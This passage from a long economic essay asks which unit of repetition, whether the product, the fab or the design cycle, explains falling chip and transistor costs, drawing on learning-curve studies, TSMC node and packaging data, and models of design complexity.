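Flamm attributes the excess to temporary causes such as swings in demand, stronger competition and shorter product lives. Memory prices in Hutcheson's data support this. The price of a bit barely changed between 1992 and 1995, although annual shipments of bits rose almost fivefold. The price then fell by 64% in a single year. Production costs cannot have stayed flat for three years and then dropped by almost two thirds, so much of the price movement must have come from changes in profit margins. Memory prices were unusually high in 1995, which weakens the comparison between the two halves of the decade. This does not support the product view, though, because growth in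 the number of chips explains neither the pause nor the drop.

### Whether transistors still get cheaper

The period since about 2012, when the 28-nanometre node entered mass production, is a harder test for the product view. Milind Shah of Google told a chip engineering conference in 2023 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at that node and had stayed flat since. Or-Bach, who reports the remark, runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips and had made the same claim in 2014. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* goes further, describing the finding as an increase since 2012 in the cost of 100 million logic gates, the small circuits that make up processors.

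Creative Strategies dates the change later. It describes transistor costs as flat or falling only slightly for several generations, then rising at TSMC's N2 node and its successor, A16. In its model, a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 at TSMC's N5 node and about $11 at A16. The firm is more confident in the direction of costs than in the exact figures, because it had to estimate wafer prices, yields and density.

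Estimates for N2 depend largely on the wafer price. At a rumoured $30,000, the transistors in the worked example would cost about 30% more than those made on N3. Jones, who writes for the analysis firm TechInsights, considered that price too high for large orders. Jones also put high-volume N3 wafers thousands of dollars below $20,000, so the wafer price may rise by more than 10–20% from N3 to N2. The price per transistor could therefore plausibly fall slightly or rise substantially. None of these estimates matches the old pattern, in which a new node cut the cost per transistor by about half.

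Chen finds in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes* that TSMC's density gains have fallen short of a doubling since the move from 7 to 5 nanometres. TSMC (2026) announced in April that its A13 node, due in 2029, will take up only 6% less area than A14. When density rises by a few per cent, even a small increase in the price of a wafer cancels the saving per transistor.

Fabs kept making transistors after 2012. If cumulative output had doubled only four times since then, the earlier learning rate of 43% would have made transistors about 90% cheaper. Costs instead stayed flat, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that the number of transistors made drove the earlier fall. If shrinking transistors drove it, costs would be expected to flatten once each shrink added less density and cost more.

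The best reply is that a transistor on a new node is a better product. TSMC reports that N2 uses 30% less power than the previous node at the same speed, or runs 15% faster at the same power. These gains matter to buyers of AI hardware, who pay for computing speed and electricity. But the gains come from changing the transistor, not from making more of the same one.

### AI accelerators and the growing package

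AI processors, known as accelerators, further complicate the product view because they are getting bigger. A scanner can print at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, which is called the reticle limit. TSMC makes larger products with CoWoS, a form of advanced packaging that sets chips side by side on a shared base.

TSMC now produces packages with a base 5.5 times the reticle limit, or about 4,700 square millimetres. Converge Digest reports that TSMC plans a version of 9.5 times the limit for 2027. For 2028, the company plans a version of 14 times the limit, with about ten large computing dies and 20 memory stacks. Its base would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, a sixth of the area of a 300-millimetre wafer. A larger version is planned for 2029.

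So far, size has not prevented good manufacturing results. TSMC has achieved yields above 98% on its 5.5-reticle packages, according to Design & Reuse's *TSMC Highlights 2nm and Advanced Packaging Progress* (2026). Larger versions may be harder to make. A Reuters report reposted on SemiWiki says that the materials in a package expand at different rates as it heats up, and that large packages can bend and crack. The analyst Ian Cutress says this is an issue for Nvidia's Rubin processor. TSMC is also developing another packaging technology, CoPoS, to control future costs, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of the company's October earnings call.

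The product view's prediction for these parts depends on what counts as a unit. If it is the package, AI accelerators are being made in larger units. The same total base area yields only about 40% as many 14-reticle packages as 5.5-reticle ones, so engineers get fewer chances to practise, and each failure can waste around 30 expensive components. Learning should slow, though perhaps not by much. If the slope that Sweerts and colleagues found for energy technologies applied to chips, which it may not, a package 2.5 times larger would lower the learning rate by only about 0.6 percentage points.

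If the unit is the component, the prediction reverses, because a package with ten dies and 20 memory stacks gives engineers 30 chances to practise placing a part. They would also need that practice, because if one failure ruins the package, a 99% success rate per placement means only 74% of packages will work. Raising the success rate to 99.9% increases that share to 97%.

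## Is the production plant the unit that matters?

The production plant could explain falling chip costs if larger plants make each chip more cheaply, or if the people who run a plant keep getting better at it.

### Why costlier fabs can make cheaper transistors

Suppose that two fabs built t years apart process the same number of wafers over their lives. The plant cost per transistor then changes by a factor of

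2^(t/R) ÷ 2^(t/D)

where R is the number of years in which the cost of a fab doubles, and D is the number of years in which transistors per wafer double. Rock's law puts R at four. If D is two, a fab costs twice as much after four years but fits four times as many transistors on each wafer, so the plant cost per transistor halves.

| Fab cost doubles every | Transistors per wafer double every | Plant cost per transistor after four years |
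|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 50% of its earlier level |
| 4 years | 3 years | 79% |
| 4 years | 4 years | 100% |
| 4 years | 11 years | 155% |
| 9 years | 2 years | 34% |
| 9 years | 11 years | 106% |

The nine-year figure is closer to how fast fab costs have risen since the mid-1990s. The 11-year figure is roughly how long density would take to double under TSMC's current plans, since its A14 node should follow N2 by about three years and be close to 20% denser. The plant cost per transistor would then rise slowly, even with the slower rise in fab costs.

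All of the saving in this table comes from density, and a costlier fab only adds to the cost of a transistor. Expensive plants are therefore compatible with fast progress but do not explain it. The extra money did buy the machines that print smaller features, so the fab's cost is part of the cost of shrinking transistors. It does not show that larger plants bring savings.

Depreciation of plant equipment can also look like learning. Accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years and then stop counting it against the wafers, so a wafer from an ageing fab can look cheaper in the accounts even if nobody has learned anything. TSMC began producing N3 wafers in volume in late 2022. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst noted that some of the equipment would be fully written off by 2027, and the company's finance chief, Wendell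 Huang, replied that margins on earlier nodes were generally very high after that point.

Counting whole fabs as repetitions does not explain the fall in transistor prices either. Even if the number of fabs ever built had grown a thousandfold between 1976 and 2005, which is a generous assumption, it would have doubled only about ten times. At a learning rate of 11% per doubling, the most that Sweerts and colleagues' line gives for very large units, costs would have fallen by 69%. The price of a transistor fell 21,000-fold, which would require a learning rate of 63% per doubling of fabs.

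### What a fab learns

Much of the learning in a fab consists of finding and removing the causes of defects. If fatal defects land at random, the share of dies that escape them is

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

The area is the size of one die in square centimetres, and the defect density is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. Their product is the average number of fatal defects per die.

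| Die area | Yield at 0.5 defects per square centimetre | Yield at 0.1 defects per square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square centimetre | 61% | 90% |
| 8 square centimetres | 2% | 45% |

Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a fab about 50% more working dies if the dies are small, but about 25 times as many if they are large. Many AI processors use dies close to 8 square centimetres, so their makers gain much more from a cleaner process than makers of small chips do. The formula somewhat underestimates how many large dies work, because real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without any, and designers often include spare circuits so that a die with a defect can still work.

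As much as 90% of a chip's output may be defective early in the product's life, but the failure rate can fall below 10% with experience, according to *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994). The paper cites an OECD estimate that yield factors accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

If yield rises from 10% to 90% and wafers cost the same to process, each working chip costs one-ninth as much to make. At a learning rate of 20%, a cost reduction that large takes about ten doublings of cumulative output.

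A large fab is a good place to make these improvements because its output comes in small, separate pieces. Suppose engineers take 50 wafers with 600 dies each and change one setting, such as the temperature of a heating step, for half of the wafers. If the yield is around 60% and dies fail independently, chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by about 0.6 percentage points, so a two-point improvement would stand out clearly. Dies on the same wafer do not fail entirely independently, so a real test needs more wafers, but a fab that starts 100,000 a month can spare them.

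Engineers cannot build 50 nuclear reactors, alter half of them and scrap the ones that turn out badly, as they can with wafers in a fab. The argument that small units allow more repetition therefore applies inside the fab, with the wafer as the unit.

But making more wafers does not always speed up learning. A wafer takes months to pass through the fab, and starting twice as many does not shorten the wait for results. Engineers also do much of the work of improving a process before volume production begins. In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield close to 90% on a test memory circuit for A14, a node it will not produce in volume until 2028. A memory circuit is easier to make than a full processor, but the result shows that a process can improve a lot before customers buy any chips made with it.

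### A large plant made of repeated tools

A fab is one investment, but it consists of hundreds of machines that its owner can replace separately. A scanner that prints one layer on a wafer every 30 seconds can print at most 86,400 layers in a 30-day month, enough for 1,440 wafers if each needs 60 layers. A fab that finishes 30,000 wafers a month would therefore need at least 21 scanners. Technicians who maintain one scanner can apply what they learn to the other 20.

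Companies can also add these machines in stages. TSMC is expanding N2 production in several phases at two sites in Taiwan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. In October it was still converting equipment from its 5-nanometre node, N5, to make N3 wafers in Tainan, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). It can also shift some capacity between N7, N5 and N3. Companies can therefore reuse much of a fab for later nodes.

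Conversion is one part of a large expansion. TSMC's N3 capacity was 120,000 to 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and is expected to reach 180,000 by the end of 2026 and 210,000 by mid-2027, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대*). TSMC is also adding N3 fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, although in the past it did not expand a node that had reached its planned capacity.

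Intel has gone further and tried to make entire fabs repeatable. Under its Copy Exactly policy, engineers develop a process in one fab, then duplicate the equipment, settings and procedures as closely as possible in others. Each new fab should then start near the yield the first has already reached. The drawback is that engineers who discover a better setting cannot simply adopt it at their own site, because the fabs would no longer match.

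A fab is still not fully granular, because it needs a clean room and at least one of every essential machine before it can finish its first wafer. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to bring up to full production. A fab is therefore lumpy for a company entering the industry, but much less so for a company expanding from several existing fabs.

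### Whether learning stays in the plant

If the plant were the unit of learning, a company would lose some of its progress when it moved production to another site. Irwin and Klenow quote two conflicting accounts. In a 1988 study of the Japanese industry, Yui Kimura argued that learning transfers only partly between plants, because yields often depend on conditions at the particular plant. IBM's engineers reported in 1982 that any breakthrough in yield quickly spread to other production lines. Staff at its plants in Sindelfingen, Germany, and Burlington, in the United States, regularly compared the causes of defects in the same memory chip, and yields rose at both plants.

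Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, help to reconcile these accounts. They found that some knowledge is specific to the place where engineers develop a process, and that companies effectively lose it when they transfer the process to a manufacturing fab. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had dedicated development facilities, put them near their manufacturing fabs and used the same equipment in both. Companies can therefore move knowledge between plants, but doing so takes effort.

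TSMC's practice fits these findings. It gives its newest node priority for land in Taiwan because production teams have to work closely with research and development. Its foreign fabs are also less profitable, and TSMC expects them to reduce its overall gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later, as they account for more of its output. The lower margin is weak evidence of lost learning, because higher wages and construction costs abroad could also cause it.

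Hatch and Mowery also found that the learning curve results from deliberate efforts to improve yields, not as a by-product of volume. Introducing a new process disrupts learning on a fab's existing processes because engineers leave them to fix the new one. If volume alone drove learning, the existing processes would keep improving at the usual rate as long as the fab kept using them to make wafers. The slowdown suggests that engineers' time is the scarce input, and that a larger fab helps only if it has more engineers or gives them better data.

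### Learning rates for firms and countries

The best-known estimates of learning rates for chips follow companies or countries, not individual plants. Irwin and Klenow studied seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, from 1974 to 1992. They had quarterly shipments for 32 companies and an average price for each generation, but no production costs. They therefore inferred costs from prices, using a model in which each company chooses how much to produce given what its rivals produce:

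cost = price × (1 − market share ÷ 1.8)

The figure 1.8 is their main assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price, and using other values made little difference. In this equation, cost means the expense of making one more chip, minus the value of what the company learns by making it. A company with 20% of the market would have a cost equal to 89% of the price.

They then related these costs to each company's experience, measured as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of everyone else's. The learning rate averaged 20%, with estimates for individual generations from 10% to 27%. A company learned about three times as much from one of its own chips as from a rival's, and it made no difference whether the rival was in the same country. But rivals together typically made more than three times as many chips as the company did, so their output added more to its experience than its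 own output did.

These results show that some of what a company learns stays within the company, but they don't show whether it stays within a single plant. Irwin and Klenow note that they could not test this without data on individual plants.

*Learning by doing and multiproduction effects over the life cycle* (Siebert 2002) applied a different model to similar data for one generation, the 64K chip. Most companies sold several generations at once, so making more of one lowered the price they could get for the others. Siebert estimated a learning rate of 28% after allowing for this, compared with 51% in a model that treated each generation separately. Even the lower estimate is above Irwin and Klenow's average. Siebert also found that learning was fastest early in a chip's life, and that costs rose when a company produced more in a given quarter. This is the opposite of an economy of scale,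 but a quarter is too short to show what a company would save by building a larger fab.

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) studies foundries instead of memory makers. It uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, in which chip designers reported what they paid for wafers and which country the wafers came from. The survey covers about a fifth of all wafers made for companies that own no fab. It does not identify the foundry, so the paper treats each country as a single supplier. This is a reasonable approximation for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but it combines all of TSMC's Taiwanese fabs.

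Their estimate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

| Experience included | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

The pattern comes from countries that adopted a technology late. China, for example, entered the market for 90-nanometre wafers at a lower price than Taiwan and Japan, and its price then fell slowly. If China learned only from its own output, its experience grew a great deal while its price fell little, which implies slow learning. If it also learned from earlier producers, it already had considerable experience when it entered, and its low entry price is evidence of fast learning.

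In Goldberg and colleagues' preferred estimate, which has a learning rate of 22.3%, a supplier learns roughly seven times as much from one of its own wafers as from a foreign wafer of the same technology. They suggest that customers and equipment makers carry knowledge between foundries. Because learning crosses borders so readily, it is hard to attribute to individual plants.

### Whether learning carries over to the next generation

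Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory usually did little to reduce the cost of the next, making a meaningful difference in only two of seven cases. Seven companies without earlier DRAM experience successfully entered the market for the 64K chip, while five existing producers left. Goldberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that producing a wafer of a different technology gives a supplier 18% as much experience as producing one of the same technology.

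The gap between the two studies is smaller than it seems. In the two cases where Irwin and Klenow found a meaningful effect, making a chip of the previous generation added 36% and 13% as much to learning as making a current one. Goldberg and colleagues' 18% lies between these figures, and it is an average over many technologies, which could include some with no carry-over.

The two studies also define experience differently. Irwin and Klenow counted only the previous generation, whereas Goldberg and colleagues counted everything else a country's foundries had made. A foundry also runs many technologies at once, often on similar machines, so it has more chances to apply a lesson from one to another.

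The prices also measure different things. Memory buyers pay for working chips, so higher yields directly reduce the cost of what they buy. Foundry customers generally pay for wafers and bear part of the risk of low yields, so wafer prices may not reflect all of the improvement in yield. If knowledge of machines carries over from one process to the next but the search for defects starts again each time, wafer prices would show more carry-over than memory prices. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it.

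The type of chip cannot be the whole explanation. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found "pervasive" learning between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their data without power. Gruber suggests that this could explain why Intel led the EPROM market for several generations.

The evidence for carry-over in foundries also has a weakness. Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for wages, lasting differences between countries and changes that affected every country at once, but not for improvements over time within one country, such as better research or training. Costs at Taiwan's foundries could have fallen for those reasons while their total output grew, and the model would attribute some of that fall to experience.

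### How far prices can reveal costs

All of these learning rates depend on assumptions about profit. If TSMC kept the price of a wafer constant while its gross margin rose from 56%, its long-run minimum target, to the 67.7% it reported in mid-2026, the cost of the wafer would have fallen by 27%, but a learning rate estimated from the price alone would be zero.

Prices can also hide high costs early in a product's life. A company that expects to learn from production may accept a low margin at first to win orders and gain experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's prices would typically have been about 9% higher if its foundries had ignored the value of future learning. Their model accounts for this effect, unlike a simple comparison of price and output.

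Irwin and Klenow's average learning rate of about 20% is more reliable than their estimate for any single generation of chips. When they allowed costs to drift over time for reasons other than experience, the average fell only to 18%, but the estimate for one-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%, and the estimate for four-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%.

Siebert's correction for companies that sell several generations of chips also gives inconsistent results. It lowered the estimated learning rate in a 2002 study, but an earlier conference paper by Siebert, *Multiproduct Firms, Learning by Doing and Price-Cost Margins*, reported higher learning for such companies. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (2009) also found that allowing for competition between a company's own products raised the estimate. All three studies used DRAM industry data.

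### Whether production learning could produce Moore's law

If the cost of a transistor halves every two years, it falls 32-fold in a decade. The number of doublings of cumulative output needed to achieve this through learning alone is

doublings = ln(32) ÷ −ln(1 − learning rate)

| Learning rate | Doublings needed | Growth in cumulative output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.9 | 8 billion-fold |
| 20% | 15.5 | 47,000-fold |
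| 22% | 13.9 | 16,000-fold |
| 28% | 10.6 | 1,500-fold |
| 51% | 4.9 | 29-fold |

At a learning rate of 20%, cumulative output would have to almost triple every year for ten years. Hutcheson's figures for 1976 to 2005 imply much slower growth. In an average decade, the cumulative number of devices rose about 4.6-fold and the cumulative area of silicon about 3.4-fold. At that learning rate, this growth would have made production only 1.5 to 1.6 times cheaper. The cumulative number of transistors rose faster, about 64-fold a decade, but even that would have made production less than four times cheaper.

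The required growth looks attainable only at the 51% rate, and Siebert rejected the model that produced that rate. Learning in production at the rates researchers usually find is therefore far too slow to account for Moore's law.

Output of each new generation of chips starts from zero, so it can grow thousands of times over within a few years, and Irwin and Klenow's learning rates describe this period. But costs start again too. Suppose every generation of memory chip costs $20 to make at first and $2 once the fab has mastered it, and each holds four times as many bits as the one before. The fab cuts the cost of a chip tenfold within each generation, but a mature chip always costs $2, so the long-run fall in the cost of a bit comes entirely from the fourfold increase in bits.

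Learning still determines when the new generation becomes worth making. At first, the new chip costs $20 and does the work of four old chips that cost $8 in total. It becomes cheaper once its cost falls below $8, which takes about four doublings of output at a 20% learning rate, or 17-fold growth. If the new chip held only 20% more bits, its cost would have to fall to $2.40 to match the old chip's cost per bit, which would take about 9.5 doublings, or roughly 720-fold growth. As density gains shrink, a new generation requires much more learning before it saves money.

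TSMC's accounts show that new nodes take a long time to become as profitable as established ones. The company expects starting N2 production to reduce its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the second half of 2026. It expects N3 to reach its average margin in the same period, almost four years after N3 volume production began. These margins also depend on prices and equipment costs, so they do not measure how quickly the fabs improved.

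## Is the design cycle the unit that matters?

Production learning is too slow to account for Moore's law, so most of the fall in transistor costs must have come from new generations of technology. The design cycle may therefore be the unit that drives progress. On this view, chips improved quickly because engineers could replace their designs every few years, whereas power station designers may wait much longer to try again.

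### Process nodes and chip designs

The term "design cycle" covers two cycles. A process cycle ends with a new node, which means new machines, materials and recipes for making transistors. A chip cycle ends with the tape-out of a new design, often for a process that fabs already run.

The chip cycle is now much the shorter of the two. Nvidia plans to update its AI accelerators every year and introduce a new architecture, or basic design, about every two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Meta, the owner of Facebook, designs a family of accelerators called MTIA, and the dates for its next two chips are in a Chinese news report by 杨 from September 2026, *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*.

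| | Recent and planned versions | Time between versions |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC process nodes | N3 in late 2022, N2 in late 2025, A14 in 2028 | About three years |
| Nvidia accelerators | Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027, Feynman in 2028 | About one year |
| Meta accelerators | MTIA 450 in the first half of 2027, MTIA 500 in late 2027 | Six to twelve months |

Google and Amazon have kept a similar pace. Google released its Trillium processor in late 2024 and Ironwood in late 2025, and Amazon released Trainium3 a year after Trainium2.

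Release dates can slip. In July 2026, Nvidia's Kyber racks, each built to connect 144 Rubin Ultra packages, were rumoured to be delayed from 2027 to 2028. *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) points out that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, insisted the roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour. In November, Nvidia reported that it had shipped its first Rubin systems and that its roadmap was on track.

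Companies also run several projects at once, so a yearly release does not mean that engineers design a chip in a year and then apply what they learned to the next one. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia has cut the time between new central processors from four years to two, probably by adding a second design team. A second team would double the number of releases without making either team faster.

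Meta's schedule gives the designers of one chip little time to learn from the previous one. Meta received the first 12 samples of MTIA 450 from TSMC on 1 September 2026, about six weeks before the design of MTIA 500 was due to be finished. Its engineers could use results from the samples to fix a serious mistake in MTIA 500, but they had little time to rethink the design. Most lessons from MTIA 450 will have to wait for the chip after MTIA 500.

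Some releases also contain less new design than others. Rubin Ultra will gain much of its speed from four computing dies in one package, whereas Feynman will have a new architecture and stacked dies. Counting each as one design cycle gives adding dies the same weight as designing a new architecture.

### A model of improvement by trial and error

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) offers the most useful theory for this question. It aims to explain why costs so often follow Wright's law and why some technologies have higher learning rates than others. It models a technology as a set of components, which can be physical parts or manufacturing steps. The total cost is the sum of the component costs.

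Components depend on each other, so a change to one can alter the cost of several. In the simplest version, each component affects d components, including itself. Improvement then proceeds by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the changes if the combined cost of those components falls, and otherwise go back to the old version.

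Consider a technology with one component, whose cost can take any value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the current cost is 0.5, half of all trials will beat it. At a cost of 0.01, only one trial in a hundred will. A successful trial halves the cost on average, but each halving makes the next success half as likely. The average cost after t attempts is

cost = 1 ÷ (1 + t)

Doubling the number of attempts therefore eventually halves the cost.

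Dependencies make progress harder. Suppose each change affects three components. A trial now succeeds only if three random costs add up to less than the current three, and halving the current total makes that about one-eighth as likely. In general, once the early stage is over,

cost ∝ (attempts)^(−1/(γ × d*))

γ (gamma) measures how quickly better versions of a single component become rare. If γ is 1, halving the cost that a new version must beat makes it half as likely to succeed, and if γ is 2, a quarter as likely.

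The design complexity, d*, equals d when every component affects the same number of components. When the numbers differ, the component that is hardest to improve determines d*. Engineers can improve a component by changing it or another component that affects it, and the easiest change disturbs the fewest components. The value of d* is the number disturbed by the easiest change for each component, taken at its largest across all components.

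The formula turns design complexity into a learning rate per doubling of attempts:

| γ × d* | Fall in cost per doubling of attempts | Growth in attempts needed for a 32-fold fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 32-fold |
| 2 | 29% | 1,024-fold |
| 3 | 21% | 32,768-fold |
| 6 | 11% | 1.07 billion-fold |

A γ × d* of 3 gives roughly the 20% learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips. Doubling it to 6 almost halves the learning rate, but squares the number of attempts needed.

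The model also suggests why some technologies improve in jumps. McNerney and colleagues simulated a design with seven components, one of which was much harder to improve than the rest. As the others got cheaper, that component made up most of the total cost, which then stayed flat for long periods before dropping suddenly. Lithography may have been such a bottleneck. Research funding for extreme ultraviolet light, which the newest scanners use to print very fine patterns, began around 1995, and the technology took about 25 years to reach production, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor design and manufacturing*.

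Real engineers do better than the model's random search because they know some physics and remember what failed. The model also keeps the pattern of dependencies fixed, although engineers often improve a technology by changing that pattern. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. They propose testing the theory by charting the dependencies in many technologies and comparing d* with past learning rates. But nobody has a good independent measure of γ, so an analyst can explain any learning rate after the fact by choosing a suitable γ.

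### Why billions of transistors need not slow progress

The number of components does not appear in the exponent, so a technology with a million components will eventually improve by the same percentage per doubling of attempts as one with ten, if γ and d* are the same. This could help explain how a product with billions of parts improved so quickly, since in the model progress slows when more parts have to change together.

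But the exponent describes only the later stage of improvement. Designs with more components improve slowly for longer at the start, because each attempt changes a smaller share of the total. If every transistor were a separate component and each attempt changed three, engineers would need more than 300 million attempts to change each of a billion transistors once, which would take longer than any chip company could have waited.

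Companies avoid the problem because the transistors are mostly copies. A better recipe for depositing a film improves every transistor on the wafer at once. Designers also assemble most of a processor from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells, so an improved cell can appear millions of times on the same chip. In the model, the components are therefore closer to the hundreds of process steps and standard cells than to the billions of transistors. Repetition within the product speeds up progress because each improvement applies to many copies, even if people learn nothing from making the later ones.

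It is less clear that chips have a low d*. Circuits on a chip can be fairly independent, but the manufacturing steps affect one another. For example, a hotter heating step may improve one film and damage the layer beneath it. Intel's Copy Exactly policy, which stops engineers from freely adjusting settings at their own fab, makes sense only if small changes can have unexpected effects elsewhere. Chip manufacturing may therefore have improved quickly despite a high d*.

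The value of d* also depends on how finely an analyst divides the technology. McNerney and colleagues note that a chart of whole systems, such as a car's electrical and fuel systems, generally gives a different complexity from a chart of individual parts. An analyst using the theory doesn't have to choose a unit of size, but still has to decide what counts as one component.

### Why a generation cannot be a single attempt

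Suppose each process node counts as one attempt and γ × d* is 3. Going from the first node to the fifth in a decade would cut costs by about 42%, whereas Moore's law requires a 32-fold fall over the same period. The gap is even wider for an established industry. Intel had used 14 nodes by 2008, and going from 14 to 19 would cut costs by only about 10%.

The attempts that matter must therefore be much smaller than product generations. An attempt can be a process engineer trying a new temperature on 25 wafers, a designer simulating a different circuit layout, or a toolmaker testing a new lens. A company may make many thousands of these attempts in one design cycle and discard nearly all of them.

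If simulation is reliable, companies can try out designs without manufacturing them. 杨 reports that Meta's first MTIA 450 samples performed within 2–3% of what simulation had predicted before tape-out, and that engineers ran one of Meta's own AI models on the chip on the first day of testing. This suggests that much of the trial and error now happens before tape-out, though one company's account of its own chip does not show how accurate simulation is in general.

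Companies can also reject a whole design before they make it. Meta cancelled Olympus, a chip planned for 2028 or 2029 that would have both trained and run AI models. Cost was one of the main reasons. A Meta vice-president said that paying about 30% more for a chip that did both jobs would be unacceptable at the scale Meta was planning.

Counting finer attempts does not by itself explain the rate of improvement. With γ × d* at 3, total attempts would have to grow 32,768-fold in ten years, or almost threefold every year. That is about as demanding as the output growth that production learning would have needed. Companies might manage it for a few years as simulation becomes cheaper, but could hardly sustain it for half a century.

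A new node can help by restarting the search from a better position, much as each generation of memory chip starts its own learning curve with more bits per chip. If each node halves the starting cost, five moves to a new node cut costs 32-fold with the same number of attempts on each node.

In this version, the design cycle matters because it lets the industry start a new search when the old one is running out of improvements. The speed of long-run progress depends on how often a new search begins and how much better its starting point is. The model doesn't explain either, because it assumes a fixed range of possible costs.

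### The equipment behind each new node

Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, gives one account of where the better starting points came from. In this account, companies such as Nikon, Canon, ASML and Applied Materials develop new generations of manufacturing equipment, and a chipmaker adopts a new generation once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind the best available. Chip designers then determine how much extra performance they get from the additional transistors.

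The history of Intel's processors allows a rough test of the design-cycle view. Intel adopted 14 generations of equipment between 1971 and 2007. Pillai measured processor performance by how quickly each chip ran standard programs:

| Period | Annual growth in processor performance |
|---|---|
| 1971–1989 | 28.4% |
| 1990–2000 | 50.2% |
| 2001–2008 | 22.9% |

Intel changed generations about every four and a half years in the 18 years to 1989, and every two years in the next 18. Performance growth almost doubled in the 1990s, when the cycles became shorter, as the design-cycle view predicts.

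The years after 2000 fit it less well. Intel still moved to new equipment about every two years, yet performance growth fell by more than half. Pillai attributes the slowdown to chip design. Intel had extended one approach from the Pentium to the Pentium 4, until the chips produced too much heat. Designers then put several processors, or cores, on each chip, which used the extra transistors less effectively. Short process cycles did not guarantee fast progress when designers could not turn more transistors into more speed. This limit applies less to AI accelerators, because most AI calculations are easy to divide among many small processors.

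Shorter cycles also brought smaller steps. The transistor size in Intel's processors fell tenfold over the four generation changes to 1989, an average reduction of 44% per change. Over the next nine changes it fell 22-fold, or 29% per change. Intel changed generations more than twice as often in the second period, but on a logarithmic scale transistors shrank only about 35% faster. Four early changes are a small sample, and Pillai treats the size of the step as roughly constant. Even so, the dates suggest that a company gains less than it might expect from dividing the same progress into more generations.

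It is also uncertain whether short cycles cause fast progress or result from it. In Pillai's model, chipmakers adopt new generations sooner when equipment makers innovate faster. Short cycles would then result from fast progress, and a chipmaker could not speed up progress just by changing nodes more often. The estimates depend on that model, but under any model a chipmaker has to wait for a new scanner to be invented before adopting it.

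This account also weakens the case for counting chips as the units that drive learning. Toolmakers sell far fewer machines than chipmakers sell chips. If better machines were the main source of progress, the most important learning took place in an industry that makes few units and sells each at a high price, although chip sales still paid for the machines.

### Progress without production

Production is not always necessary for rapid improvement. Funk and Magee (2015), in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, studied technologies that became better or cheaper before anyone sold them in volume. *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, Funk's article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the study covered 13 technologies that grew out of advances in science, and that most of their rapid improvements came from new materials that made better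 use of some physical effect.

A learning curve based on cumulative output cannot explain this, because output was close to zero. Laboratories can make many attempts without producing anything for sale, which supports counting experiments instead of products. But the 13 cases show only that fast improvement without production is possible, not how much of the progress in an industry with enormous output, such as chips, came from research.

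Production experience seems to help companies move from one process to the next. Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that chipmakers were more likely to adopt a new process technology if they had production experience with the generation immediately before it. Experience with older generations made no detectable difference, and neither did knowledge from other companies in the same region.

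This suggests that useful experience lasts for about one process cycle. A company with three decades of production has little advantage in adopting the next process if it skipped the last one. Cumulative output, the measure in Wright's law, would then give too much weight to old production.

The knowledge behind this finding could have come from production or from design. A company that makes the previous generation has also helped develop its process, hired the right engineers and won customers who want the next one. Cabral and Leiblein found that large companies and memory makers were also more likely to adopt, so resources and product type matter too. Adopting a process is also different from making chips cheaply with it. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory rarely made the next one cheaper. Both results can hold if experience helps a company start a new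 process but not run it at a good yield.

### How designers came to work without a fab

If every attempt at a new chip required a new fab, only a few companies could make any. In the 1970s this was close to the truth. The companies that designed chips also made them, and each kept its design rules secret. These rules specify, for example, how wide a wire must be and how far it must be from the next one. *Interfaces, Modularity and Ecosystem Emergence* (Kuan and West, 2020) describes how publicly funded researchers separated chip design from manufacturing.

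Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox wrote simplified design rules that used proportions instead of fixed measurements. A rule might require a wire to be three units wide, and the length of the unit depended on the fab. When a fab learned to print finer patterns, the unit became shorter and the same drawing still worked. Mead's colleagues also created an open file format, so designers could describe a chip without a manufacturer's own software.

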